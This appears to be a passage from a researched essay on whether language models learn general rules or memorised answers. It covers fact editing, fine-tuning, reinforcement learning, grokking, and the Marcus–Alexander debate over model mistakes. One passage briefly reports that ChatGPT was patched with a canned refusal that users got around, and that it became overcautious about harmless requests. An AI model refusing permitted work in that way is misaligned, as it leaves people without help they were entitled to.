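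Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the model. For popular subjects, the Llama model scored 57% on logical consequences with the fact in the prompt and 22% with ROME. On facts that should have stayed the same, it scored 78% and 21%. These figures come from a small 2023 model, but size alone did not help. The far larger GPT-3 scored only 31% on logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer. But a fact in the prompt works only while it is there, so somebody has to decide which facts each conversation needs.

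Another remedy is to edit a fact's consequences along with the fact. If researchers edit a model to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, it may still name Jill Biden as First Lady. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from a large database of facts, such as that the First Lady is the president's spouse. Before changing the model, their program uses these rules to work out what else should change and asks the model for any missing names. It then edits the original fact and the derived ones together. This raised MEMIT's score on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%.

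However, ChainEdit only stores conclusions it has worked out in advance, which is a quick way of adding rows to LOOK-UP's table. The score on two-step questions, which the rules mostly do not cover, rose only from 34% to 37%. Sometimes no rule can settle what should follow from an edit. If Alice becomes Carol's sister, one of them may need a new father, but nothing in the edit determines which. That ambiguity also makes the low scores on RippleEdits a little less damning.

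Making many edits does more harm than making one. Park and colleagues changed 1,000 facts in a Llama 3 model in batches of 100. After they edited it with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer 97% of the time but kept only 31% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. With SUIT, another editing method, it kept 74%, because SUIT removes from each key the part that many subjects share. When Park and colleagues made the same changes one at a time with MEMIT, the model gave neither the new answers nor the old ones.

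### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning adjusts many more of the model's numbers, and the developer does not have to specify where to make the change. Its effects can spread well beyond the training examples, as they did with InstructGPT. It is hard to predict how far they will spread in a particular case, partly because what looks like one fault may have several causes inside the model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, looked for those causes in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected ten types of school mathematics problem, five per model, that the model usually got wrong. For each type, they searched for a small set of internal units that they could switch off to correct the answers. On problems that required dropping the lowest score before taking an average, switching off 0.26% of the eligible units raised Qwen's accuracy from 4% to 94%. When they reworded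 these problems but kept the mathematics the same, switching off the same units raised accuracy only from 3% to 16%.

Across its five types, Qwen gained an average of 87 percentage points on the original wording and 15 on the new wording. Llama gained 75 and 46. The units were involved in the mistakes, because random sets of the same size achieved little even after the same search procedure. But much of what the researchers found in Qwen depended on how the problems were worded. The repair would have seemed almost complete if tested only with new names and numbers.

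When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected units on a mixed set of failures, Qwen's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, rose from 80% to 91%. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, it rose from 75% to 78%, which could easily be chance. Ordinary fine-tuning to repair mistakes in school mathematics raised Qwen's GSM8K score almost as much, to 88%, but cut Llama's from 73% to 50%.

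The choice of training examples matters as well as the method. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read chart legends. Qwen3-8B could usually read a legend but often failed to match its entries to the right line or bar. Fine-tuning on examples chosen for the model's weak points raised its matching score from 52.9% to 69.0%, while the same amount of training on random examples raised it to 61.5%. On ChartQA, a separate benchmark of questions about charts, the targeted training raised the score from 83.8% to 84.3% and the random training lowered it to 82.7%. The targeted training therefore carried over to ordinary charts, though the gain was only half a point.

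Fine-tuning can also wipe out abilities unrelated to the training examples. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to classify requests to a voice assistant, using the SNIPS-7 dataset. The model's score fell from 39.3% to zero on the mathematics benchmark MATH and from 56.1% to 1.8% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Its average on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks fell much less, from about 66% to 58%.

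Most of the lost skill was probably still in the model. Tang and colleagues attached a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that adjusts the last internal numbers before the model chooses a token. Scores recovered to 35.8% on MATH and 36.0% on HumanEval. A network that small is unlikely to have supplied so much mathematics by itself. More likely, the model had learned to reply with a category and no longer wrote solutions. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on DROP, a set of reading questions that require some arithmetic, it lost only about six points on MATH.

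### Does reinforcement learning spread further?

Fine-tuning makes the tokens of an example answer more probable, whereas reinforcement learning works on answers that the model writes itself. One common method compares several attempts at the same question. If *r* is an attempt's score, the method pushes its probability up or down in proportion to

*A* = (*r* − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

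Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right, with right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has only about an 8% chance of producing a right answer among eight. This kind of reinforcement learning is therefore good at making an occasional success reliable, but poor at teaching the model to solve problems it never gets right.

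*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by changing the rules after training. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as ten in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the new rule. Further fine-tuning lowered the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the training used compass directions and the test used left and right. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

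Those results do not show that learning from examples always produces memorisation. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt gave the same rule throughout training, so a model could ignore it without doing worse. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the rule in the training prompts and found that fine-tuned models then followed rules they had not seen. When the examples also included worked reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle. Much of the original difference seems to have come from training on examples that never varied the rule. Chu and colleagues also had to fine-tune their model first, because otherwise it did not follow the answer format well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

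Reinforcement learning also does not train for anything its score leaves out. This is, in effect, Arena's explanation for why longer reasoning did not help on BullshitBench.

### Missing skills and unused skills

The arithmetic of the eight attempts suggests that training should repair a failure more easily if the model already has most of what it needs. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 182 hard mathematics problems, writing down for each one the key idea that makes it solvable. For the locker puzzle, that idea would be that only square numbers have an odd number of divisors.

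Researchers asked twelve models to solve each problem with and without its key idea. GPT-5.4 solved 67% of the problems unaided and 87% with the idea, while the small Qwen3.5-4B improved from 26% to 56%. Part of the gain may come from how much of the solution the ideas reveal, since the researchers had the solutions when they prepared them. When GPT-5.4 wrote the ideas without seeing the solutions, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose by 13 points instead of 21. That was still more than the 10 points it gained from a step-by-step plan by GPT-5.4.

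Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned three Qwen models on 709 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, each with a proof. Before the training, the models had 294 failures in which they also couldn't state the key idea when asked. In half of these, the model could solve the problem once given the idea, so it had the skill but had not found the approach. In the other half, it failed even with the idea. Fine-tuning repaired 30 of the 147 failures in the first group (20.4%) and 10 of the 147 in the second (6.8%).

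The difference fits the theory, but the same training also made many right answers wrong. Of the three models' 546 answers, 205 were right before fine-tuning and 193 afterwards. Since at least 40 wrong answers became right, at least 52 right answers must have become wrong, a quarter of the original 205.

Changes that large in both directions suggest that chance played a big part. A model that can solve a problem with a hint probably also solves it now and then without one, so it would have a better chance on a second try even without training. Running the untrained models again would show how much of the 20.4% came from training rather than luck. Scott Alexander's retest of GPT-3's failures had the same weakness.

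A gentler form of training did better. A copy of the model is given the key idea and guides the original, which isn't. A cap limits how strongly the copy can discourage a choice that the original would probably make. Qwen3.5-9B's score on the 182 problems rose from 38.5% to 44.0%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it to 32.4%. All three models also improved on every other mathematics benchmark in the study, none of which drew on the qualifying exams. Qwen3.5-9B became hardly any better at stating key ideas when asked, so it had apparently learned to use them without learning to identify them.

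### Old fixes on new models

A new model can make earlier fixes unnecessary. But an instruction added as a fix stays in the system prompt until somebody deletes it, and few developers check whether it still has any effect.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, checked this for the AI agents that edit his personal files, which cover job applications, language study and deadlines. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might happen again, he added either a written rule or code that catches it. He later chose five old failures and recreated the files as they had been just before each fix. For each failure, he gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times without the fix and three times with it.

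The agent finished four of the five tasks. The old failure did not occur in three of them, with or without the fix. In the fourth, the agent was supposed to update a count in the documentation after adding a new file of instructions. It forgot to do so when there was no check, and the check caught the mistake every time.

By the same calculation as for Smith's questions, three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 63%. To see whether better models explained the clean runs, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried older models on two of the tasks. In one, the original agent had put a dash in a cover letter where his rules forbade it. An older model did this once, and the check rejected the letter. In the other, the agent had greatly overestimated how long simple jobs would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did so, and the written rule against it made no difference. Better models therefore didn't make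 that rule useless, and it may never have worked.

The recurring failure had less to do with the model than with the files. Of the 118 failures in his records, 48 were out-of-date statements in the documentation. He added a check for files that have to change together, but then the counts went wrong, and after he added a check for those, the documents referred to scripts that no longer existed. A new form of the failure appeared within one to nine days of each check. A better model may miss fewer updates, but the files will keep changing, so the check on the counts is worth keeping. The written rules are easier to test. He could delete one and run the old task thirty times, and if nothing went wrong, the failure rate without the rule would almost certainly be below 10%.

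## When does training on more cases produce a general rule?

The gains from fine-tuning carried over to new problems in some of these experiments but hardly at all in others, and it is difficult to find out why in a large model. Researchers have learned more from tiny networks trained on a single kind of arithmetic problem. They can list every possible question, test the network on every one it wasn't trained on, and then examine its internal workings to check whether it uses a procedure suited to the problem.

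### Grokking

On a clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and the same kind of addition works on a clock with any number of hours. A clock with 97 hours has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible additions. A network can memorise the additions in its training data, as LOOK-UP would, or it can learn the rule and answer all 9,409.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network inside large language models, on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. In one run, on the equivalent of division with 97 numbers, the network trained on half the table. It answered nearly all of its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but it took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half,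 with very little progress in the first 100,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking. Anyone who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of the 12,769 additions on a 113-hour clock. The finished network adds by turning around a circle:

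1. It converts each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number. With *k* = 1 this is the number's place on an ordinary clock face.
2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

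The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With a single value, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Removing any of the five circles from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. The network therefore relies on this procedure, which works for every pair of numbers. Freeborn considers modular addition his clearest example of a system moving from memorisation to systematic understanding, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar view. The network understands only a very small subject, but it meets the standard of having an internal procedure that fits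 that subject.

The procedure also formed well before the test scores improved. The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes, its score on unseen additions stayed low, but its answers to the training questions depended increasingly on the five circles. The score jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers. Testing the network on unseen additions before then would not have revealed the procedure, even when it was nearly complete.

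Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the network's internal numbers slightly at every step, making solutions that need large numbers harder to maintain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises an explanation by Varma and others, in which training favours whichever solution, memorising or the rule, needs smaller numbers. Memorising needs larger numbers with each extra example, while the rule needs the same size for any number of examples. If each memorised answer added one unit of size and the rule took 1,000 units, training would favour memorising for 500 examples and the rule for 4,000. The theory predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorising if trained further on few enough examples, and experiments confirmed this. Training that favours smaller numbers is at least one way for a network to acquire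 the compact rules that a finite rulebook needs.

Grokking also occurs with multiplication. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers trained a network of the same design to multiply on the 113-number clock. It memorised its examples by about pass 500 and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 networks trained on multiplication grokked, after delays about 3.5 times as long as for addition. But on sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few chosen digits contain an odd number of ones, accuracy on seen and unseen cases rose together.

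### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

Chatbot users often explain a task by giving a few examples in the prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied when a model can learn a task this way if the task was not in its training data. Their tasks were like working out the prices of eight groceries from receipts that show only quantities and totals. Each task had its own hidden list of eight prices, the totals included some random error, and a prompt contained up to 16 receipts.

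A model can succeed by recall. It compares the receipts with every price list from training and gives each list a weight proportional to *e* raised to −2 times its total squared error. If one list has a squared error of 1 and another has 3, the first gets *e*⁴, or about 55, times as much weight. This is the best possible method for familiar price lists but fails when the true prices are new. A model can instead calculate the prices from the receipts, which works for any list.

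Raventós and colleagues varied the number of price lists in training while keeping the total number of prompts the same. With up to about 64 lists, the model behaved as if it were recalling them. With more, it moved towards calculating, and it crossed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Extra training on the same lists made the model worse at new ones below this threshold and better at them above it. The improvement came even though recall would have given slightly lower errors on the training lists, so the model had learned a more general method than the one its training rewarded most.

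The threshold rose slowly as the tasks got harder. It roughly doubled each time the number of prices doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the number of possible price lists grows exponentially.

Later studies found similar transitions but disagree about how permanent they are. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), models past the threshold kept moving closer to both the recall method and the general one, and in some cases they approached recall faster. They might therefore switch back to recall if training went on long enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that, in its setting, a model trained on more than about 7,000 tasks would never switch back.

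The number of tasks is also an incomplete measure of variety. A model trained on a million price lists for cheap groceries might still be unprepared for expensive ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the training tasks ranged, which is a kind of diversity distinct from their number. When diversity was low, their transformers could solve new tasks only from the same range as the training tasks, but with enough diversity they could solve tasks from the whole space.

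### Arithmetic by many shortcuts

Real language models do not always learn such neat procedures. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) as they answered short calculations such as 226 − 68. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons, or individual units, in each of 16 layers did most of the computation for each operation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns in the numbers.

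One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range slightly more probable. Several such patterns together can give an answer that no single one can. Suppose one pattern favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three.

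To check that the model uses these patterns, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on calculations that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on those that did not fit.

The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a table and an algorithm. It can't be a table of answers, because about 3,200 neurons handle roughly half a million possible subtractions. But the patterns have gaps. For example, a neuron that usually responds to even numbers may not respond to 226. When the model got a calculation wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker.

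Like Llama, the clock network adds up several imperfect clues, so the two differ less than they first appear to. But the clock network's clues all come from the same structure and apply to every pair of numbers, while Llama's apply to some calculations and miss others that look just like them.

There was also no sign that a better method was about to take over. In Pythia, the patterns built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and switching off the relevant ones ruined the model's accuracy at every stage. The models may rely on these patterns partly because of how they read numbers. Llama 3 turns each whole number up to 1,000 into one token, which hides the separate digits that people use to carry and borrow. Models that read one digit at a time may learn something closer to the school method.

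### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions that have nothing to do with the shape of an orbit.

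Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended on a single mass and ignored distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law all five times, so it was possible to pass the test.

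Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly did poorly at predicting the remaining forces, even though their training text must have contained Newton's law many times.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always choose a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept the distinctions it needed to predict moves and blurred the others. Similarly, a model can predict where a planet will be next without calculating a force.

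Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up instead. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and a model starts with no information about which tokens represent neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found only a blurred map of space inside the original model. They then trained models on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions a model could use. The table shows how well probes could read two kinds of information from these models, where 1 is perfect.

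| Past positions available | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points evens out small errors. So the model that predicted best had learned a law, but the less fundamental one. Finding forces with a probe doesn't prove that a model would use them in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. But the reply weakens the conclusion that transformers learn only scraps of rules. A transformer can learn a compact rule for orbits, and the data and design affect which rule it learns.

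### What decides the outcome

The variety of training examples seems to matter most. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Removing five points would therefore make it about five to eight times as long. The long delay in grokking results from scarce examples and disappears when there is plenty of data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of an addition table because networks that see more of it generalise without first getting stuck.

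Pressure towards simple solutions can help a model learn a general rule from fewer examples. In Power and colleagues' experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other settings. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. But Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only source of this pressure. Random noise in training may also help. In the price-list experiment, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the model's predictions less accurate.

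A larger model can memorise more cases before it has to learn a general rule. Raventós and colleagues' smaller model crossed the threshold at 2,048 to 4,096 price lists, about an eighth as many as the main model. But widening the main model did not change its threshold, so size raises the threshold only up to a point.

Longer training helps only if the other conditions are right. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with about 10.6 million internal numbers trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It got about 98% of familiar calculations right, but none of the 40 combining 5 and 7, which the researchers had kept out of its training data. Some rules may also be too complicated for a given network to find. Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalise on a table built from the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

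### One patched example or thousands

Training on a single corrected example gives a model almost no variety to learn from. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on Kévin's car wash question until it recommends driving. The model could learn to link driving with the words "car wash", or it could learn the general rule that an object has to be at its destination. Both produce the same answer, so the example doesn't favour the general rule. One example may be enough if the model already has the rule but fails to use it, as some models could solve hard mathematics problems once they had the key idea.

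With thousands of examples about flat tyres, dogs at the vet and watches at the repair shop, storing separate answers takes up a lot of the model's capacity, and a shared rule becomes worthwhile. But the simplest rule that fits might be "take the vehicle", so the examples also have to include trips where nobody needs the car, such as going to buy a gift card.

Variety in the training examples matters for the same reason. Ten thousand questions about cars may teach a model about cars without helping it notice that a tailor needs to see the trousers. Nobody knows how many examples would be enough, and the thresholds for price lists can't be used to estimate how many questions about errands a model would need.

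### From small networks to chatbots

Grokking networks go through the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Language models usually see most of their training text far fewer times, and that text is much more varied. Long delays like those in modular arithmetic should therefore be less common. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and needed an unusual set-up.

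The closest evidence from large language models comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), which reports "local grokking". After the model memorised a group of training data, it took some time to generalise from it. This delay varied between groups and was often longer for those memorised later. A chatbot may therefore have a general rule for one subject while still relying on memorised answers for another. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) also reports that performance fell and then rose again as models reused the same data, but describes this only as reminiscent of grokking.

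An experiment by Charles Jin of MIT falls somewhere between the small networks and chatbots. Jin trained a language model on programs that control a simple robot, Communications of the ACM reports. Halfway through training, the programs it wrote had correct grammar but did the wrong things. About three-quarters of the way through, more than 90% of them worked. Jin could also use a probe to read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal numbers, and a control experiment suggested that the probe had not just learned to work them out itself.

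Nobody can explain a chatbot as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained their network. Their explanation took a great deal of work by hand, even though the network had only one layer and one task. Another difficulty, as Raventós and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. For example, walking to the car wash and walking to the tyre shop could be two tasks or two examples of one task.

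## Do the remaining mistakes show that models do not understand?

Nobody can yet take a chatbot apart the way Nanda and colleagues took apart their small network, so most arguments about whether chatbots understand start from their mistakes. The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who understood a subject would not make certain mistakes about it.
2. Language models make those mistakes.
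3. Correcting a mistake leaves its cause in place, so the model will fail on similar questions.

If all three premises are true, models do not understand the subject, even after the correction. Whether the first is true depends on how often people who understand a subject make mistakes about it. Few people dispute the second, and experiments can partly settle the third.

### Why Marcus and Davis collect errors

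In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that newer models avoided some of the failures he and Davis had found in GPT-3, and were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he thought they still lacked "cognitive models of the world", meaning internal representations of things, people and causes that a system can use to work out what will happen. He thought it mattered little whether a model still failed on a particular question, as long as the same general kinds of failure kept occurring. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many of them in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

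Marcus described an early example of the problem to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. In 1998 he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could repeat some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training examples fitted "repeat the number" and "repeat everything but the last digit, then write 0" equally well. Marcus concludes that neural networks are good at filling in gaps between their examples and bad at going beyond them. This conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since Goddard and colleagues' transformers did go beyond the range of their training tasks once those tasks were varied enough.

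Soon after ChatGPT came out, Marcus and Davis set up a public collection of its errors, and they gave three reasons for it in Communications of the ACM. First, answers vary at random, so one example proves little. Second, OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a right answer came from a very similar example in that data. Models do arithmetic better with common numbers such as 24 than with rarer ones such as 23, which suggests that similar training examples help. Third, there is too much to test. Marcus and Davis had been looking for failures for three years before it occurred to them to check whether the models could count.

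They also described a patch that fits their argument well. After users got ChatGPT to write that race and sex determine who is a good scientist, OpenAI made it answer such requests with a largely canned refusal. People got around the refusal by asking indirectly, and ChatGPT became far too cautious about some harmless requests.

### Smith's examples

Gary Smith, who suspected in 2022 that people were writing GPT-3's answers, still thinks that correcting one answer does not fix others. In Mind Matters' *Illusions* (2025), he asks GPT-5 to explain the comedian Will Rogers's joke that when the Okies left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. The joke mocks Californians, because it requires the people who left to be below Oklahoma's average but above California's. Suppose the people who stay in Oklahoma average 110 on some test, an equal number who leave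 average 90, and Californians average 80. Oklahoma's average then rises from 100 to 110, and California's rises too, because 90 is more than 80.

GPT-5 got the joke wrong in five of six new chats. In one of those five, it said that the newcomers were less intelligent than Californians, which would have lowered California's average. Smith concludes that GPT-5 does not know what an average is. But GPT-5 can calculate averages, and it got the joke right once, so it more likely had the necessary knowledge and usually failed to use it.

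Smith's other example, in *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (Mind Matters, 2025), is a choice between two $1,200 loans for a refrigerator. One lasts a year at 12% interest and costs $106.62 a month, and the other lasts 20 years at 1% and costs about $5.52 a month. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both chose the first because its payments add up to less. They ignored the fact that a dollar paid in 20 years is a smaller burden than one paid now. For someone who can earn 5% on savings, the first loan costs about $1,245 in today's money and the second only about $836.

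This is bad advice, but many people who understand loans well enough to manage their own would also compare the totals. Smith predicts that trainers could teach a model the right answer for particular loans without preparing it for variations on them. He did not test this, and in the fine-tuning experiments some corrections carried over to other inputs and others did not.

Another article in Mind Matters describes an answer Smith once got from a model, which claimed that Russia had sent bears into space and even gave the bears' names. Good models now answer that there were none, and the article attributes the change to a "Band-Aid". Its evidence is that the answer changed, but the answer would also change if the newer models were simply better.

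### Searle's stronger claim

Marcus and Smith imply that a system that stopped making such mistakes would have a better claim to understanding. But in Searle's Chinese Room, a person who understands no Chinese gives perfect replies in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols. If Searle is right, following such rules is never enough for understanding, however good the results.

A common reply is that the person, the rule book and the room together might understand Chinese, even if the person alone does not. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group compares the person to a neuron, which understands nothing by itself but is part of a brain that does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the whole book, so that nothing was left outside the person's head, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

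Searle's argument, like Block's, does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so correcting a chatbot's mistakes does not weaken it. Citing miscounted letters as evidence that models do not understand is a different argument, which better models could undermine.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander thought newer models were already undermining the argument that such mistakes show a lack of understanding. In January 2020, Gary Marcus had published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 failed, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. GPT-2 answered five. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander gave nine of those problems to the latest version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. He also tried a similar question for each problem to check that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples by hand.

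Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus finds simple tasks that a new model can't do and says they require real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and Marcus finds harder ones.

Some of the answers counted as failures may also have been reasonable. GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus marked wrong because people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. But hardly anyone in New Jersey would mention in English that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

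If a task requires a model of the world, a system that does it reliably must have one. If the task can be done some other way, an earlier system's failure did not show that it lacked such a model. Marcus can reply that failing his tests shows a lack of understanding, while passing them shows nothing. This is consistent, but no number of passes could then change his mind, and his argument depends entirely on whether new failures keep appearing. Alexander concedes that Marcus may be right in the end. A version of ELIZA that stopped greeting people in the middle of a conversation would be better than the original but still not intelligent.

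In a second reply, Alexander turned down Marcus's bet about GPT-4 because he also expected it to fail many questions. They disagreed about what those failures would mean. Alexander thinks that people have only patchy models of the world, built up from simpler pattern-matching. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%. He also pointed to dreams, in which people accept absurd events as normal, and to the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. The man would not say what colour the bears there were, because he had never seen them.

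One child is a very small sample, and her score doesn't show whether she made the same kinds of mistake as GPT-3. Luria's peasant may have been able to draw the conclusion but thought it wrong to vouch for bears he had never seen. If so, his example supports a slightly different point, that a wrong answer can come from how someone interprets the question.

### The bet with Vitor

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader named Vitor $100 about AI-generated images. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Drawing the scene correctly requires compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they fit together. Vitor thought that getting such details right required an internal model of the world.

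They agreed on five prompts, including one for a picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best model available would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures matched the prompt in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Pictures from | Model | Prompts right | Who decided |
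|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Edwin Chen's data-labelling company, Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Alexander first claimed victory in September 2022, judging that Imagen had drawn three prompts correctly, and withdrew the claim after Surge disagreed. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, objected that five prompts were far too few and that ten tries at each made the test too easy. He was right about the ten tries, because a model that draws each prompt correctly only 6.7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5), and so an even chance of winning the bet. Marcus preferred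 Winoground, a 1,600-item test in which a system matches pictures with captions that contain the same words in a different order. People scored about 90%, and none of the models its creators had tested did much better than chance.

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o drew all five pictures correctly on the first try, a much stronger final result than the bet required. He took this as support for his view that understanding is only the matching of deeper patterns. But GPT-4o still failed when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted that the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

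In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He had half a dozen failures within an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

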